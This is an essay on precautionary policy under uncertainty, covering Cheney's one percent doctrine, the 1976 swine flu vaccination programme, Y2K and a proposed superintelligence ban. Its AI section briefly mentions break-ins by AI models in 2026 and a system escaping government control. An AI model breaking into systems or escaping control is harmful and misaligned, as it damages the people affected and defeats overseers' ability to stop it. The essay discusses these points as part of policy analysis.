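A person who empties her pension because she expects the world to end mostly harms herself, but when a government bases its policy on a possible catastrophe, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. The best-known example is from November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, when CIA director George Tenet told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, who reads out his account of the meeting in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

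Suskind called this the one percent doctrine. It is almost purely a conditional policy, because Cheney didn't ask anyone to believe that al-Qaeda was getting a bomb. Cheney added that the question was not about analysis or the weight of the evidence.

A 1% chance of a terrible loss is a good reason to act, but a much weaker one than certainty. Suppose a nuclear attack on a city would do 1,000 units of harm, and that either of two responses would prevent it:

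| Response | Cost | Net gain if the attack is certain | Expected net gain at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the scientists and watch their contacts | 1 | 999 | 9 |
| Invade a country | 100 | 900 | −90 |

Questioning the scientists makes sense on either view, so Cheney didn't need his doctrine to justify a vigorous response to the news from Afghanistan. The two views differ on the invasion because the doctrine makes a precaution against a 1% threat look a hundred times as valuable as it is. A government that looks for 1% threats will find many. If it found a hundred and spent 100 units on each, it would spend 10,000 to avert an expected loss of 1,000.

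The doctrine also removes any reason to check whether the threat is real. Someone who thinks the threat has a 1% chance of being real would not invade without better evidence. A perfect inspection is worth 9 units to her because it gives her a 1% chance of discovering a real threat and gaining 900 by stopping it. Someone who treats the threat as certain will invade whatever the inspectors find, so the inspection is worth nothing to him.

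### How much did the doctrine have to do with Iraq?

In *Panic Attack*, Judis (2006) follows Suskind in linking the doctrine to the invasion of Iraq. On this account, Cheney applied the same reasoning to the possibility that Saddam Hussein would develop a nuclear weapon and give it to terrorists. Judis warned that the approach could lead to a succession of wars, the worst form of the security dilemma, if countries such as India and Pakistan adopted it.

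Historians give the doctrine less support than the story suggests. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two schools. One holds that the administration of President George W. Bush mainly wanted to protect the country from weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. Bush wrote that before September 11 Saddam had been a problem America might have been able to manage, but that his view changed after the attacks. His change of view resembles Cheney's reasoning, since the attacks had revealed nothing new about Iraq. But Robert Jervis, who belongs to this school, thought that Bush and his colleagues believed Iraq was running these weapons programmes. If so, they were acting on a false belief rather than on a hypothesis they thought 1% likely.

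The other school thinks the main aim was to preserve American dominance, in some versions by spreading democracy. Two former officials lend this view some support. Tenet doubted that the weapons were the principal cause of the war, and Bush's press secretary, Scott McClellan, thought removing the danger was primarily a means of reshaping the Middle East. If they were right, the doctrine at most helped the administration sell a war it wanted for other reasons.

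The doctrine fits best with the supposed link between Iraq and terrorists, for which there was little evidence. One reviewer in *A Roundtable on Melvyn P. Leffler, Confronting Saddam Hussein* (McCoy, Citino and colleagues, 2024) reports the historian Leffler's view that assumptions and fears drove Bush's estimate of the threat more than verifiable intelligence did. A CIA (2023) review of Leffler's book lists fear, power and hubris as his main causes of the war, and adds that they did not make it inevitable. The doctrine was probably one influence among several.

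*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* argues that the administration set such a high standard for successful weapons inspections that they were almost certain to fail. People who treated the threat as certain would do this, but so would people who had already decided on war for another reason. Leffler disagrees with both explanations and thinks Bush remained undecided until January 2003. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of the feared weapons. The war killed nearly 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

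### The pandemic that never came

In early 1976 a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, after catching a flu virus similar to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. That pandemic had killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the new virus, but nobody found it spreading outside the camp.

The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, according to *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg's 1978 report for the US health secretary. They did not argue about these figures at the meeting. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote a memo that called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating the whole population. President Gerald Ford announced the programme later that month.

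Vaccination began on 1 October and reached 45 million people in ten weeks, according to Sencer and Millar's *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, in vaccinated people, and officials stopped the programme on 16 December. The pandemic never came. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counts 1,098 patients who fell ill that autumn and winter, 532 of them soon after a swine flu vaccination. Some of the 532 would have fallen ill anyway. The Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?* puts the excess at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 450 in all.

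The absence of a pandemic doesn't show that the advisers were wrong, since they had privately given that outcome at least an 80% chance. Their mistake was to treat two decisions as one. The manufacturers had to decide quickly whether to make more vaccine, because they were about to slaughter the roosters they needed for fertilised eggs. But nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, and never got an answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because vaccination takes two weeks to work, and air travel could spread the flu across the country before then.

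Invented figures show why the advisers should have discussed their probabilities. Suppose a pandemic would kill 30,000 Americans. Vaccinating all 213 million people in advance would prevent half of those deaths, while stockpiling the vaccine and waiting for a second outbreak would prevent a quarter.

| | Chance of a pandemic | Expected lives saved | Expected cases of paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
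| Vaccinate everyone in advance | 2% | 300 | 2,130 |
| Stockpile and wait | 2% | 150 | 43 |
| Vaccinate everyone in advance | 20% | 3,000 | 2,130 |
| Stockpile and wait | 20% | 1,500 | 426 |

At 2%, vaccinating in advance saves 150 more lives but paralyses about 2,100 more people. At 20%, it saves 1,500 more lives and paralyses about 1,700 more people. A reasonable official might stockpile in the first case and vaccinate in the second. Nobody knew about this side effect in March, but Alexander had a general reason to expect something like it. He thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies.

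Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, later explained the committee's logic with a table of four outcomes. Neustadt and Fineberg report in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, that he saw avoidable harm to public health in only one of them, a pandemic without a programme. He counted a programme without a pandemic as harmless, but that was the outcome in which the patients were paralysed. Sencer similarly assumed that a false alarm would cost only money when he argued in his memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

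Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the specialists for trusting theories with little evidence behind them too much, and for deciding more than they had to. Sencer and J. Donald Millar, who had both helped run the programme, still thought thirty years later that it was "better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction", but they accepted that the decision to start vaccinating could be seriously questioned. They also recalled that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, although Sencer's memo had listed its 450,000 American deaths among the opening facts. Their maxim is sensible when overreacting costs only money, but when a precaution can itself injure people, officials have to compare those injuries with the ones it might prevent.

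### When nothing happens

Everyone could see that the swine flu had not spread, but a precaution is harder to judge when it may have removed the danger. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that they would fail or make errors when 1999 became 2000. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost of preparing at about $300 billion worldwide, and Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* gives an estimate of £20 billion for Britain alone. Only minor problems followed, which is what people should have expected whether the repairs had worked or the danger had never been serious.

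Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to prepare for Y2K than Britain or the United States and had little more trouble. The economist John Quiggin (2004) concluded in *The Y2K scare* that most of the spending had been unproductive or misdirected. The Conversation's article argues, however, that software companies distributed their repairs worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves. This argument is good for standard software but weaker for programs that a bank or ministry had written for itself, since no foreign company could repair those. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, called the effort a success that may have prevented serious disruption, but noted that some organisations had replaced hardware when a software repair would have been enough.

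Unlike a hypothesis about extinction, the millennium bug could often be tested, by setting a computer's clock forward. Organisations could therefore have repaired the most important systems and left many of the others until they failed. Quiggin (2005), in *Y2K scare*, argues that large institutions tended to respond excessively to the problem, even if they had procedures for avoiding waste. Blame may explain part of this, because a manager would have to answer for a payroll system that failed on 1 January but could defend overspending by claiming that it had prevented a failure.

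### False alarms and ignored warnings

A false alarm may also make people less likely to respond to the next warning, though the evidence is mixed. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who studied evacuations in the Carolinas for two hurricanes in 1996, found little sign that an unnecessary warning about the first had made people ignore the second. The tornado study covers many more events, but it measures deaths and injuries, so it doesn't directly show that people ignored warnings.

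Neither study is much of a guide to a rare national programme. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes an "enduring public backlash" against flu vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg, writing only two years after the programme, thought its effect on public opinion was small and might have been positive, because millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time. They admitted that nobody had good information. The damage to the CDC's reputation among doctors, journalists and politicians was much clearer.

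Governments also make the opposite mistake of ignoring unlikely disasters, which can be far more harmful. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that US agencies often do this, and found no public regulatory assessment that tried to calculate the value of reducing pandemic risk. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 had killed 22 million people by 2022. Agencies neglect such risks partly because voters don't reward politicians for preventing a disaster that might happen decades later.

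Even a long series of false alarms could be worthwhile compared with losses on this scale. Sencer and Millar put the direct cost of the 1976 programme at less than $500 million in 2006 dollars. Fifty such programmes would cost under $25 billion and paralyse about 22,500 people. If one of them coincided with a real pandemic and saved 500,000 lives, most people would think the other forty-nine justified.

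This calculation assumes that people keep responding. If each false alarm put off one in twenty of those who would otherwise have come, 60% would still come after ten false alarms but only about 8% after forty-nine. The programme for the real pandemic would then save far fewer lives. A government that expects to issue many warnings therefore has good reason to tell people that most will be false.

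### What precaution about AI asks of sceptics

People have to make the same choice about advanced AI without knowing how it will turn out. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international halt to its development. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 strengthened the case for some restrictions, although none of those models could have threatened humanity.

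In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments already have a legal duty to act. They derive it from the precautionary principle and from the right to life in international law. They point out that most experts who warn of extinction don't claim it is probable, so the argument requires sceptics to accept only that the risk is above zero and that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction.

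A sceptic can accept both claims without supporting a ban. If she thinks the risk is 1%, she may be willing to make companies test their systems, keep a reliable way to switch them off and report accidents, because these measures cost fairly little. A ban costs more, so before supporting one she needs to know how much of the risk it would remove.

About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a ban that delayed it by ten years would lead to 60 million preventable deaths. About eight billion people are alive, so the ban would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save, on average, as many lives as the delay would lose. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% should support the ban only if she thinks it would remove at least three-quarters of that risk. If she puts the chance at 10%, she needs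 to think it would remove at least 7.5% of the risk.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, the ban would have to lower the risk by 3.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, so someone who puts the risk at 1% should oppose even a ban that eliminated it. Supporters answer that more limited AI tools could supply many of the medical benefits during a ban. If the tools supplied nine-tenths of them, the original threshold would fall to 0.075 points. Giving weight to future generations could lower it much further.

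Opponents also doubt that a ban would reduce the risk. If careful developers obeyed it and reckless ones didn't, it might increase the danger. Governments would need extensive powers to inspect computer chips and data centres, and might abuse those powers. A sceptic who takes these objections seriously has to subtract the risks a ban creates from the risk it removes.

Phillips-Robins would have agencies do calculations of this kind. He rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks because it gives no definite answer, and he rejects the idea that some risks are too uncertain for numbers. He argues that a person at a crossing has to cross or wait, and that either way she acts as if she had a probability in mind. But this proves only that she has to choose, because in Ellsberg's urn problem, sensible people can make choices that fit no single set of probabilities. Phillips-Robins also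 wants agencies to explain their reasons in words, especially when the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. The numbers are still useful for the AI ban, because they show that two people who agree on a 1% risk may disagree only about how much of it a ban would remove.

### Who writes the story and who sets the odds

In 1976 Sencer chaired the advisers' meeting, wrote the memo and ran the agency that carried out the programme. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing this kind of work for AI risks. One group would write detailed stories about possible catastrophes. Independent insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each catastrophe was and how much damage it would do. An agency would publish the stories and the revised risk estimates, and the process would repeat.

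US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Such detail makes the damage easier to estimate, but the chance of exactly that attack is tiny, so someone has to add up the chances of all similar attacks. Carpenter and colleagues show in a mathematical model that their procedure can give better estimates than relying on past disasters alone. Their case for independence seems sound, since someone who has spent months on a story may come to find it convincing. But independence can't make up for the lack of any record of AI catastrophes for underwriters to work from.

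Carpenter and colleagues have different people do the analysis and make the decision, but the decision-maker still gets the analysts' estimate of how likely the threat is. Cheney's doctrine separated analysis from action in a more harmful way, because once the analysts' estimate reached 1%, it no longer affected the response.

Publishing the estimate with the policy would help officials change course. Ford had heard only that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. *Reflections* points out that this gave him no reason to reconsider in July, because a pandemic was still possible. If the memo had put the chance at 10%, someone could have asked whether four months without another outbreak had lowered it. Sencer was proud of refusing to give a number because he thought giving one would be unscientific. A public estimate of 10% might have brought fewer people to the clinics, but those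 who came would have known that a pandemic probably wouldn't happen.

Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking experts who won't give numbers a version of Alexander's question: "What evidence on which things, when and why, would make us change" course? They also quote a health official who thought that spending a day imagining everything that could go wrong would have revealed many of the programme's problems. If the hypothesis is untestable, the experts may have to answer that no observation would change their minds, and the policy will need some other limit.

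### Budgets, triggers and expiry dates

A spending limit is the simplest way to limit the cost, but it doesn't always hold. Congress gave the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme $135 million. The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them against injury claims, and the government agreed. The budget covered the vaccine but didn't limit the cost of these claims. A spending limit is even less useful in a war, because a government can't easily withdraw its soldiers when the money runs out. It works best for purchases that don't oblige anyone to buy more, such as telescopes or stocks of vaccine.

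Officials can also start with measures they can undo, such as stockpiling a vaccine before injecting anyone. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine and set an automatic trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. Some sceptical state officials told them they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of the virus returning. That might have been too slow, so waiting for the trigger would have put some lives at risk to avoid unnecessary injections. A trigger wouldn't help against a catastrophe that gave no warning, but officials could still undo a reversible measure if someone found a mistake in the argument for it.

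One of the better arguments for restricting superintelligence is that a government can repeal a ban but might be unable to stop a system that had escaped its control. Opponents can reply that repeal would not bring back people who died waiting for a cure that superintelligence might have found, and that temporary bans often become permanent.

After the swine flu programme, Congress's auditors recommended formally reconsidering such decisions at fixed points. Sencer objected that officials had already reconsidered theirs in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg said the December review, which stopped the programme, perhaps met the auditors' standard. They thought the June and July reviews did not, and that officials needed a written list of the original assumptions to check. Sencer and Millar add that a programme is harder to change or stop once a president has personally adopted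 it.

An expiry date makes a policy easier to stop, because the policy ends unless someone argues successfully for renewing it. The proposed ban on superintelligence has no expiry date and would last until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. If no evidence could settle that question in advance, the ban might never end, which some of its supporters would welcome. If the ban instead lapsed after ten years unless governments renewed it, its supporters would have to make their case again, with current estimates of the risk and of what society was giving up because of the ban.

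Governments may let a good precaution lapse just because nothing has happened. A householder who cancelled her fire insurance after ten years without a fire would make the same mistake. The insurance is still worth buying if a fire is as likely as before and the premium hasn't risen.
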